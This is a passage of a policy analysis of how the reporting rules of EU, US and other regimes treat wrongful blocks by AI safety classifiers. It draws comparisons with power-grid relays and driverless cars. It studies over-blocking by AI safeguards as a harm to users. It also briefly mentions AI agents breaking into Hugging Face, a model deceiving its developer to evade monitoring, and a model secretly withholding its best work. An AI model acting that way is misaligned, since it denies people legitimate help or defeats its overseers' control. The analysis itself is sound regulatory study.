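Engineers can usually tell afterwards whether a relay was right, because the relay records the currents it measures. In another case from ReliabilityFirst's workshop, a fault badly damaged part of a transformer before the relay disconnected the transformer. Engineers played the recorded currents into a relay with an additional detection method, which reacted about a fifteenth of a second sooner than the original method. They could also confirm from the damaged parts that the fault was real.

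An AI provider can replay a stored request just as easily. The provider would learn whether a new classifier blocks the request, but often not whether the classifier should block it, because that may depend on what the user intended. A medical licensing question is harmless whoever asks it, but the contest student's request for a program that tries default passwords could equally have come from an attacker.

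Reviewers would have to mark many such blocks as uncertain. Relay engineers also have cases they can't explain, but these made up only 6% of misoperations in the western grid in 2024. The unexplained share could be far larger for a cybersecurity classifier. A provider could still report the clear mistakes separately, which would give a minimum count of mistakes.

A provider would find it harder to count the harmful requests its classifier missed. When a relay fails to trip, there is usually evidence, such as damaged equipment or a backup relay that had to act, but someone who gets dangerous help from an AI model has good reason to hide it. If a provider published a good count of false positives beside a poor count of misses, critics might push it to loosen a classifier that was preventing more harm than anyone could see. People who want to misuse a model can also look for whatever a looser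 classifier lets through, whereas faults on the grid don't adapt to the relays.

The number of cases is a more manageable problem. Grid companies across North America review about 19,000 operations a year. A large AI provider might block that many requests in a day, so its reviewers would have to work from a random sample.

Electricity companies also have obligations that AI providers generally don't. A household usually can't choose who owns the wires to its home, so the law requires that company to serve everyone in its area, and regulators check how well it does so. AI users can often go elsewhere, as Hugging Face did. This difference is a good reason not to copy California's shut-off rules or Michigan's payments for AI without further argument.

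This objection is weaker against copying PRC-004, which also covers competing power plants. They have to review their mistakes because one company's mistaken trip can knock out equipment belonging to others, as the Brazilian blackout shows. An AI classifier's false positive normally harms the blocked user and perhaps the people who depend on that user, but it doesn't cause other providers' classifiers to block people.

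## European Union law: when loss of an AI service must be reported

Two bodies of European Union law could require the loss of an AI service to be reported. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the duty to report depends on the harm that follows. The EU's cybersecurity laws can require a report for the loss alone if it is large enough. Most wrongful blocks fall outside both, and some of the most important questions about reporting them still have no official answer.

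### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction is "serious" if the AI system causes at least one of four harms, even indirectly:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

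An interrupted service isn't on the list, and neither is a purely financial loss.

The reporting duty in Article 73 covers only "high-risk" AI systems. These are mostly systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage, along with some AI systems in regulated products such as lifts. The provider normally reports to the authority that polices products in the country where the incident happened. The most capable general-purpose models, which presumably include Claude Fable 5, come under a separate duty, and a voluntary code sets deadlines for it. The two sets of deadlines are nearly identical, as the European Commission's *Article 73* and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* show:

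| Harm | High-risk systems | Most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days, or 2 if it is widespread across countries | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |

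These are maximum time limits, and a provider of a high-risk system must report sooner if it has already linked the system to the harm. It can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

For high-risk systems, the reporting period can start when the deployer learns of the incident, even if the provider doesn't know yet. This matters for wrongful blocks because the hospital or company that needed the answer usually learns of the harm first. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* would give deployers 24 hours to tell the provider. If the provider then failed to answer within another 24 hours, the deployer would take over the provider's duties.

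The provider must also investigate, and must tell the authority before it alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. Under the draft guidance, these alterations include configuration changes, so a provider that wanted to loosen a faulty classifier immediately after a death would probably have to notify the authority first.

### What applies now

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed much of the AI Act. It did not change the definition of a serious incident. *Article 113* still sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. Article 73, which requires reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems, has no later date, so that duty formally already applies.

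In practice, probably nobody has to file such a report yet. The duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, the duty covers few systems, if any. The Act's transitional rule supports this reading, because it exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. But no provision suspends Article 73 outright, so a cautious lawyer might still advise a provider to report a death.

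Under the exemption for older systems, a company that starts selling a triage tool in November 2027 can keep selling copies without meeting the high-risk rules for as long as the design stays unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, a deadline that might apply to tools sold to public hospitals. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether a stricter classifier in the underlying model would count as a significant change to the tool.

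The start date of the duty for general-purpose models hasn't changed. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### Downtime in the Commission's draft guidance

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. Companies wanted clarification because many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, as DLA Piper (2025) noted. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance, which wouldn't bind courts, to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission doesn't appear to have published it by early December.

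The draft lists "temporary system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction, alongside misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour, but the Act requires reports only of serious incidents. A provider doesn't have to report that a hiring system was down for a week if applicants merely had to wait, but if a patient dies because a triage system was down for ten minutes, the provider has at most ten days to report it.

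Under the European Commission's draft, an incident would count as the cause of a harm if the harm probably wouldn't have happened without it. Several of the draft's examples involve people not getting help. In one, an AI system wrongly rates a patient as low risk, so a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. A tool that gives no answer could cause the same mistake. The draft also defines serious harm to health fairly broadly. It includes a longer hospital stay and a "clinically relevant increase in the duration of a surgical procedure", so a block that held up an operation might qualify even if the patient recovered.

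The test for critical infrastructure is much harder to meet because the Act requires the disruption to be "irreversible". The draft's examples are damage that requires physical rebuilding, essential records that nobody can restore, and equipment that takes years to replace. Most outages end when somebody restores the service, so very few would qualify. If an AI system had caused the 2025 Optus outage, 14 hours of failed emergency calls would not have met the test, though the deaths would have counted separately. If it is still unclear after two days whether the damage is irreversible, the draft calls for an initial report.

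The draft then narrows this category further. Under Article 73(9), providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws need to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. The draft extends this exemption to all the listed high-risk systems used in running roads, digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, because other reporting laws cover those sectors. But those laws mostly bind the operator, such as an electricity company, while the Act's exemption is for providers. A software firm that sells an AI system to the electricity company may have no equivalent duty, so the draft seems to excuse more companies than the Act does.

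For fundamental rights, the draft would require a report only if the breach interferes significantly with those rights "on a large scale". Those words aren't in the Act. The Commission added the condition because it worried that authorities would receive too many reports that needed no action. That worry is reasonable, but the condition would exclude a case in which a system wrongly cut off one person, however badly that person suffered.

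In one of the draft's examples, an AI system that decides where to cut electricity during a shortage uses a stand-in for household income, and so repeatedly cuts off poorer areas. The provider would have to report this as discrimination. Blocking by a safeguard might also count as reportable discrimination if it affected one ethnic group far more often than others and the difference broke a specific EU rule, but not if it affected everyone equally.

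Loss of an AI service is also unlikely to be reportable as damage to property. The draft treats such damage as serious when the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the loss must exceed 5% of the purchase price. A day's lost work on a computer that still functions doesn't qualify.

### A safeguard that works as designed

The European Commission describes a malfunction as "any function of the AI system not performing as intended", or a failure to reach the performance stated in the system's technical documentation. It describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. Anthropic planned for Fable 5's security classifiers to block some harmless requests, so on a literal reading those blocks were neither malfunctions nor incidents. The American standard for protective relays has the same weakness, since it can also leave out errors that were planned for.

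Whether a block counts as a malfunction depends largely on whose intention counts. Suppose a software company builds a triage tool on another company's model, and the model's classifier blocks a patient's case. The classifier worked as its maker intended, but the tool is meant to rank patients by urgency and failed to rank one. Because the tool is the high-risk system, it seems natural to judge the malfunction by the tool's purpose. That argument is weaker if one company makes both the tool and the classifier and has told its customers that some cases will be blocked.

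The draft's example of "misclassifications" also helps, but only in some cases. A classifier that labels a question about treating nerve-agent poisoning as a request to make a nerve agent has clearly misclassified it. But if the provider decided to block every question about nerve agents, a classifier that blocks this one has applied the rule correctly, and any mistake is in the rule.

The provider's documentation could settle some cases. If the provider states there that a tool ranks 98% of patients and the tool ranks only 90%, the shortfall is a malfunction even if the provider planned every block. A provider could avoid this by stating a lower figure, but hospitals would then know before buying the tool that it might leave one patient in ten unranked.

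After a death, the argument from the tool's purpose seems strong enough that the provider would be unwise not to report the incident. This is still an interpretation, because the draft contains no example in which a safeguard caused the harm.

### Whether any rule limits over-blocking

Article 15 of the AI Act seems the natural place for a limit on mistaken blocks. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure against attack, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interacting with other systems. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. For a triage tool, that could mean a second model or a nurse who takes over when the first model refuses.

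Article 15 sets no minimum availability and no maximum rate of false positives. It also refers to fail-safe plans, and for some systems the safe response to an error is to stop. Elsewhere, the Act requires that a human supervisor be able to halt a high-risk system. These provisions are sensible, but they leave the provider to decide how to balance the risk of stopping too often against the risk of stopping too rarely. The Omnibus postponed Article 15, along with other rules.

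The Act requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is but leaves the choice of measure fairly open. The declared figure might reveal over-blocking, depending on how the provider counts refusals. Fable 5's science score from Vals AI, for example, was far lower when refusals counted as failures. If the provider of a medical tool declared only a score that didn't count refusals as failures, hospitals would have a poor idea of how often the tool would answer.

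The EU has been more specific about safeguards that block too little. Since 2 December 2026, a provider breaks the law if it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly use its system to make realistic intimate images of somebody without consent. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, filters and usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, and say the ban doesn't cover medical images such as mammograms. A provider could be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover if its filter let too many abusive images through, but it wouldn't breach the ban if the filter blocked every mammogram. Protecting people from this abuse is a good reason for a strict rule, but the rule also gives providers a strong incentive to block too much.

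### The duty for the most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from very advanced capabilities and could affect the whole EU market or society. Providers of these models must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", even if the model isn't part of a high-risk system.

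The definition of a serious incident mentions only AI systems, and a model by itself isn't a system. The European Commission therefore applies the definition to models through separate guidelines and its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Under the Code, companies commit to looking for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to giving users and other companies a way to report them. The companies' incident reports must cover the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the model's part in it, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Companies must update the AI Office every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, then send a final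 report within 60 days. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

A hospital could use the same channel to tell a model's provider about a wrongful block. The provider would have to report it to the AI Office only if one of the four harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach, had followed.

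The Code's introduction comes close to describing over-blocking. Signatories recognize that good safety work includes "mitigating biosecurity risks without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and that this precision takes more effort than cruder methods. The passage fits the history of Fable 5's biology classifier almost exactly. But it is a statement of principle with no target, and a company that ignored it would not have to report that to anyone.

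The Code also refers to near misses, which the Act doesn't mention. A company must review its safety framework if near misses suggest that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable. The systemic risks the Code singles out are mainly chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Wrongly blocking a doctor is a near miss in the ordinary sense, but it provides no evidence of whether the model might help to build a weapon, so it probably wouldn't trigger a review.

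The Code may push companies to keep their classifiers strict. A company must review its framework if its safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective, which could happen when it loosens a classifier. The Code does not require a similar review when safeguards start blocking many more legitimate users.

Companies sometimes report incidents when it isn't clear they have to. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis (2026), who runs compliance training, argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the episode doesn't obviously fit any of the four harms, since nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running. Hennis thinks one reason to file anyway is the Code's assurance that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". That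 assurance could also make it easier to report a harmful refusal, though OpenAI was under unusual public pressure when it filed.

The Commission has also become more active. In November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### When cybersecurity law covers lost service

NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, is much closer to the telephone rules than the AI Act is. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of services that people reach through computer networks. The definition requires neither an attacker nor an injury. Companies in the sectors it covers must send a warning within 24 hours of learning of a "significant" incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice.

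Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets numerical thresholds for when a cloud service incident is significant. An incident is significant if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. It is also significant if availability is limited for more than an hour for over 5% of the service's users in the EU or over a million of them, whichever number is smaller. Availability can be limited when the service is unusually slow or some of its functions don't work.

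A provider with 10 million users in the EU reaches the threshold when more than 500,000 of them have limited service for more than an hour. That is over 30 million user-minutes, or 33 times the American telephone threshold. A provider with only 10,000 EU users reaches it at just over 500 users and 30,000 user-minutes, a thirtieth of the American figure. Small services therefore have to report outages that a telephone company in the United States would not have to report.

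These thresholds suit an outage like Anthropic's on 13 November, but not false positives. If the provider with 10 million users wrongly blocked 1% of them for five minutes every day, it would cause 36.5 million wrongful blocks a year and never reach the threshold. The regulation can combine incidents that share an apparent root cause and happen at least twice in six months, but only if their total cost to the provider, not counting users' losses, exceeds €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower.

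Under the regulation, an incident is also significant, regardless of how many users it affects, if it has caused or is capable of causing a person's death or considerable damage to their health. A single blocked request could meet that test even if the person survived. Read literally, this is the broadest rule in EU law for harmful refusals. But it probably wasn't written with refusals in mind, and a provider could argue that a classifier working normally hasn't "compromised" anything.

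### Whether a hosted AI model is a cloud service

This applies only if the provider comes under NIS2, which doesn't list AI companies as a separate sector. If an AI provider is covered, it is most likely as a cloud computing provider. NIS2 defines a cloud service as one that gives people on-demand administration of, and broad remote access to, a scalable pool of shared computing resources. According to its introduction, software delivered over the internet can qualify.

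An API that other companies use to run a model fits the definition of a cloud service quite well. Customers sign up, choose how much capacity to use and share the provider's hardware, much as they would with online storage. A consumer chatbot is a harder case, because somebody asking for a recipe isn't administering computing resources in any normal sense. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are plainly cloud providers, so customers who use Claude through them may be better covered than those who go directly to Anthropic. Apparently no court has ruled on the question.

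Whether the suspension of Fable 5 in June had to be reported depends partly on these definitions. If Fable 5 was a separate cloud service, it was completely unavailable to EU users for about 900 times the 30-minute limit. If the service was Claude as a whole, it kept running with one model missing, which might still count as limited availability. The regulation exempts scheduled interruptions, but Anthropic announced this one on the day it happened. The best argument against a duty to report is that a company doesn't "compromise" its own service when it switches off part of it to obey a government order. Anthropic may have notified a European authority anyway, but such notices are usually confidential, so the public might not know.

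NIS2 may also change. Proposed amendments were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Banks and medical devices

Banks have stricter rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. They must report major technology incidents, including those that begin at a supplier. An incident that affects critical services is usually major if it crosses at least two of the listed thresholds, which include two hours of downtime, 10% of clients affected and €100,000 in costs.

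A bank might use a hosted AI model to screen payments for fraud. If a classifier mistakes descriptions of scams for instructions for scams and blocks the model for three hours, delaying payments for 15% of the bank's clients, both the downtime and the number of clients affected are over the limit. The bank must send a first notice within four hours of deciding that the incident is major, and no later than 24 hours after learning about it.

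DORA covers events "unplanned by the financial entity", so a block the bank didn't plan for can count even if the AI company meant its classifier to block such text. This wording avoids the AI Act's problem with safeguards that work as designed, and it would be easy to borrow. But the bank does the reporting, and if it has a backup that keeps payments moving, the same block may never become a major incident.

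Since January 2025, Article 10a of the Medical Device Regulation has required a manufacturer to give warning if it expects to interrupt or stop supplying a device and this could foreseeably cause serious harm to patients or public health. The manufacturer must tell a national authority, as well as the hospitals and others it supplies directly, normally at least six months in advance, and explain why.

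The rule was a response to shortages of physical devices, but software can also be a medical device. A company whose diagnostic tool depends on a particular AI model might have to give notice if it learned that the provider planned to retire the model. The duty falls on the device manufacturer, not the model's provider, and a manufacturer can't warn about an interruption it doesn't expect. Nobody could have given six months' notice of the June suspension. It is also unclear whether software that still runs but refuses some cases counts as an interruption in supply.

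### Applying the rules to two cases

The Hugging Face lockout and a hypothetical triage case give very different results. In the hypothetical case, a hospital uses a triage tool that another company built on a hosted model. A patient arrives after breathing in a toxic chemical. The model's classifier mistakes the description for a question about chemical weapons, so the tool returns a blank response, and the patient waits too long and dies.

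| Rule | Hugging Face lockout | Blocked triage tool | How certain is the triage answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | No report | Report from December 2027 at the earliest, unless the tool is a medical device | The exception for devices is settled; the rest is interpretation |
| AI Act, most capable models | No report | Probably a report within 10 days | Interpretation |
| NIS2, model provider | No report | Report if the model is a cloud service and the block is an incident | Interpretation |
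| NIS2, hospital | Not relevant | Probably a warning within 24 hours | Depends partly on national law |
| DORA | No report | No report | Settled |
| Medical device incident rules | No report | Report within 10 days if the tool is a device | Fairly settled |
| Article 10a | No report | Advance warning only if the manufacturer expected the loss | Mostly settled |

It's fairly clear that none of these rules required anyone to report the lockout. Reading the logs of a break-in isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses, and Article 73 didn't apply in July. The duty for the most capable models did apply, but Hugging Face hasn't attributed a death, an injury or any other listed harm to the refusals. The loss of service affected one customer's investigators, far below NIS2's threshold of 5% of Anthropic's EU users. Hugging Face isn't a bank and wasn't using a medical device, so the rules for those didn't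 apply either.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in itself was reportable under the Act, and OpenAI did disclose it to the AI Office. The European authorities could therefore learn from OpenAI what its agents had done to Hugging Face, but Anthropic had no duty to tell them that its models had refused to help with the investigation. Anthropic might also have had to report those refusals if they had given the intruder time to destroy hospital records beyond recovery and someone could prove the connection.

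In the triage case, the tool ranks patients by medical urgency, so it is probably a medical device. For medical devices, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights duties. The manufacturer would instead report the death under the ordinary rules for medical devices, which already apply. Those rules cover any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance, including incidents that might have led to a death. The manufacturer might therefore have to report the same block even if a nurse had noticed the blank screen in time.

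If the tool somehow wasn't a medical device, Article 73 would apply once the high-risk rules take effect, because the Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The provider would have at most ten days to report. A triage tool that returns a blank for a poisoned patient has clearly failed to serve its purpose, though the provider could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

The model provider's duty to report is less certain. The death is one of the four harms and the Act covers indirect causes, so the main question is whether a planned block can be an "incident or malfunctioning" of a general-purpose model. A provider that intended to block anything resembling a chemical weapon could say that its model worked properly and that the tool's manufacturer should have arranged a fallback. The AI Office might well disagree, because the classifier mistook a request about a patient for one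 about weapons.

The hospital may have to report first. NIS2 covers hospitals, and an incident is significant if it causes considerable damage to other people. The hospital would send a warning within 24 hours to the national cybersecurity authority, which might not expect a report of an incident that involved no attacker.

All these duties also depend on somebody connecting the provider's record of the block with the hospital's record of the patient. Each reporting period starts only when the organization becomes aware of the incident, so if nobody makes that connection, there might be no report.

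## Rules in the United States and elsewhere

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain incidents to the state, but neither law includes loss of access to an AI service among those incidents. American regulators have paid more attention to lost service when the AI drives a car, because a car that stops when its software can't determine how to proceed can block a street.

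### What developers must report in California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The Act applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

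- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

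A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

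The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the date, a plain description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

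Members of the public can also file reports, but the Office is required to review only developers' reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). From 2027 the Office must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year.

### Whether a wrongful block could qualify

In the earlier hypothetical, a patient died because a classifier mistook a description of chemical poisoning for a question about weapons. That death isn't the first kind of incident, because nobody accessed or changed the model's weights. The second kind wouldn't cover it even if the same mistake had killed 51 patients, because the deaths must result from the model doing one of the three listed things, which don't include refusing to answer.

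As a result, a developer would have to report an incident in which its AI model knocked a group of hospitals offline in an unsupervised cyberattack and more than 50 patients died. Oddly, it would not have to report the same number of deaths if they happened because the hospitals relied on the model and it stopped answering.

Loss of control normally refers to a model that acts against its developer's wishes, and a classifier is one of the developer's means of preventing that. But the Act doesn't define the phrase, and one injury is enough, so a lawyer could argue that a provider had lost control if it couldn't switch off a malfunctioning classifier. The argument is weak, and weaker still if the developer had set the classifier to block such requests.

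Deception is the only one of the four that doesn't require harm, but the developer must be the one deceived. Anthropic's secret weakening of Fable 5's answers about language-model development doesn't qualify, because the developer was keeping something from its users. A model that secretly held back its best work from its developer might qualify if this also showed a higher catastrophic risk, but the cause would then be the model's misbehavior rather than a faulty safeguard.

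So a wrongful block almost certainly can't be a critical safety incident, and neither can most other AI incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests it did $1 billion of damage. OpenAI might therefore have had to report it in California only if its agents had deceived the company in the way the Act describes. The Legislature wanted early warning of catastrophes without burdening smaller companies, and a short list of extreme events fits that aim reasonably well.

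SB 53's publication rules come a little closer to covering over-blocking. When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses, any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on use, and a way for people to contact the developer. A company that blocks most biology questions should arguably disclose this, but it doesn't have to publish how often it blocks questions by mistake or reply to complaints.

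### Harms with no clear beginning

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined why rules like these miss incidents. They wrote eight criteria and applied them to ten cases, including a cyber-espionage campaign, sexual deepfakes and an alleged plot to use ricin. Under these criteria, five cases qualified for international action, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither.

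Gomez and colleagues object that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly depend on confirmed harm and assess each incident separately. None of their ten cases was an outage or a mistaken refusal, so the study doesn't show how their criteria would apply to one. Still, their description of "standing conditions", small harms that affect many people continuously with no single event to report, fits false positives well. They suggest monitoring the rate of such harms and acting when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses.

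Suppose a classifier normally flags 5,000 of every 10 million requests, and a regulator sets the reporting limit at 10,000. If a bad update pushed the number to 20,000, the provider would have to report it, even if no single block did much damage. This rule would catch a sudden mistake but not a classifier that was too strict from the start. Fable 5's biology classifier blocked a large number of requests from launch day, so there was no normal rate to compare it with.

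A fixed limit would deal with that problem. Gomez and colleagues cite the Bank of England, which makes financial firms decide in advance how much disruption to a service would be intolerable. A similar rule for AI could let a company that supplies a hospital choose a different limit from one that supplies a chatbot to a novelist. Suppliers would have a reason to choose lenient limits, so somebody else would need to check them.

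### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments were meant to bring the Act into line with California's law.

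The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four incidents in nearly the same words, so a wrongful block fits no better there. The differences are in how the states collect the reports:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
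| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Yearly summaries begin | 2027 | 2028 |

In New York, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation. The original Act allowed up to $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

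The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also had a different list of incidents. It included a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, but only if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. A broken classifier could have met that test by letting weapons questions through, but not by blocking doctors.

New York's law is somewhat easier to change. The state's new office must recommend any updates it thinks the law needs, and could suggest adding lost service as a kind of incident. California's Department of Technology also reviews its state's law every year, but only the definitions of which models and developers it covers. The New York department also has broad power to make rules, but the statute defines an incident, so a rule that added a fifth kind would probably face a legal challenge.

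### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government may replace both laws. An executive order in December 2025 sought to limit state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so supporters of a single national standard have turned to Congress.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would suspend state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. It would set uniform national rules for incident reporting, independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).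 Obernolte spoke of "timely reporting of serious safety incidents", which suggests a definition of an incident closer to the one in SB 53 than to the one in the telephone outage rules.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state laws and create a duty of care for AI companies, as well as letting the federal government block unsafe models. But Congress has moved slowly. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

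Both states have prepared for a federal rule by letting their agencies accept reports made under federal law if the federal requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer using this option in New York must also send the state a copy of each report. If Congress adopted a broader definition that included lost service, New York could start receiving reports of lost service without amending its own law.

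The legal pressure on developers is mostly to add safeguards. On 15 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public. These are allegations, and stronger containment during testing wouldn't necessarily make a model refuse more customers. Still, a company's lawyers will probably notice that the state sued over inadequate safeguards and that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report excessive ones.

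### Federal disputes over access

The US government has intervened in access to AI in two opposing ways in 2026. Early in the year, the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

The department clearly saw a provider's restrictions as a policy problem, but it was a customer seeking better terms for itself, and a hospital or security firm would have gained nothing from its success. The dispute also concerned uses that Anthropic had deliberately prohibited, whereas a false positive blocks a use the provider does not object to.

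In June, the Commerce Department's export-control directive cut off access because officials considered Fable 5's safeguards too weak. The Senate draft would give the government explicit authority to block unsafe models. That might provide the statutory process Anthropic asked for, though it would also make such blocks easier to order. If Congress creates this authority, it could require the government to estimate the harm to existing users before blocking a model, much as California makes utilities justify shutting off electricity.

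Neither dispute dealt with refusals to defenders such as Hugging Face's investigators, and the vetted-access programs described earlier came from the companies themselves.

### The NIST framework

NIST, whose definition of availability appeared earlier, also publishes general guidance on AI in its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023). The framework is voluntary, and NIST doesn't collect incident reports under it.

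The framework lists "secure and resilient" among the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by keeping out unauthorized users. A resilient one keeps working through unexpected events, or can "degrade safely and gracefully" when it has to. Passing a blocked question to a weaker model would be a fairly good example of graceful degradation, but returning an empty answer to a triage nurse would not.

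The framework also mentions false-positive rates as a measure of accuracy, and it calls for organizations to plan for failures in AI systems they get from other companies. NIST's 2024 companion guidance on generative AI recommends testing the fallbacks, which may include doing the work by hand. A hospital that followed this advice would have had a tested fallback when its triage tool stopped working.

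The NIST framework sets no maximum number of mistaken blocks. NIST accepts that the qualities it lists can conflict, and leaves each organization to choose between them. This makes sense for guidance that covers everything from spam filters to medical devices, but two companies could both follow the framework and have very different rates of over-refusal.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act could give the guidance some legal force. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, explain in it how they take account of national standards, and comply with it. If a developer promised in its framework to keep its false positive rate below 0.1%, breaking that promise could be a violation. But the framework has to cover only catastrophic risks, so few developers are likely to volunteer such a promise.

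### Driverless cars that stop

When a driverless car can't interpret a situation, it usually slows down, stops or contacts a remote worker for guidance. This is a safeguard, and stopping is often right. But a stopped car takes up part of the road, so stopping can harm people who never chose to use the car. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work.

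The largest episode came on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers, roughly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark, and many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained that its cars know how to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it's safe to go. On an ordinary day there are few such requests. During the power cut a great many arrived at once, and cars waited in the road for answers. Suppose the staff can answer ten requests a minute and fifteen arrive. After an hour there are 300 requests in the queue, and the newest has a half-hour wait. (These numbers are invented, but any system that sends doubtful cases to people can fail this way.)

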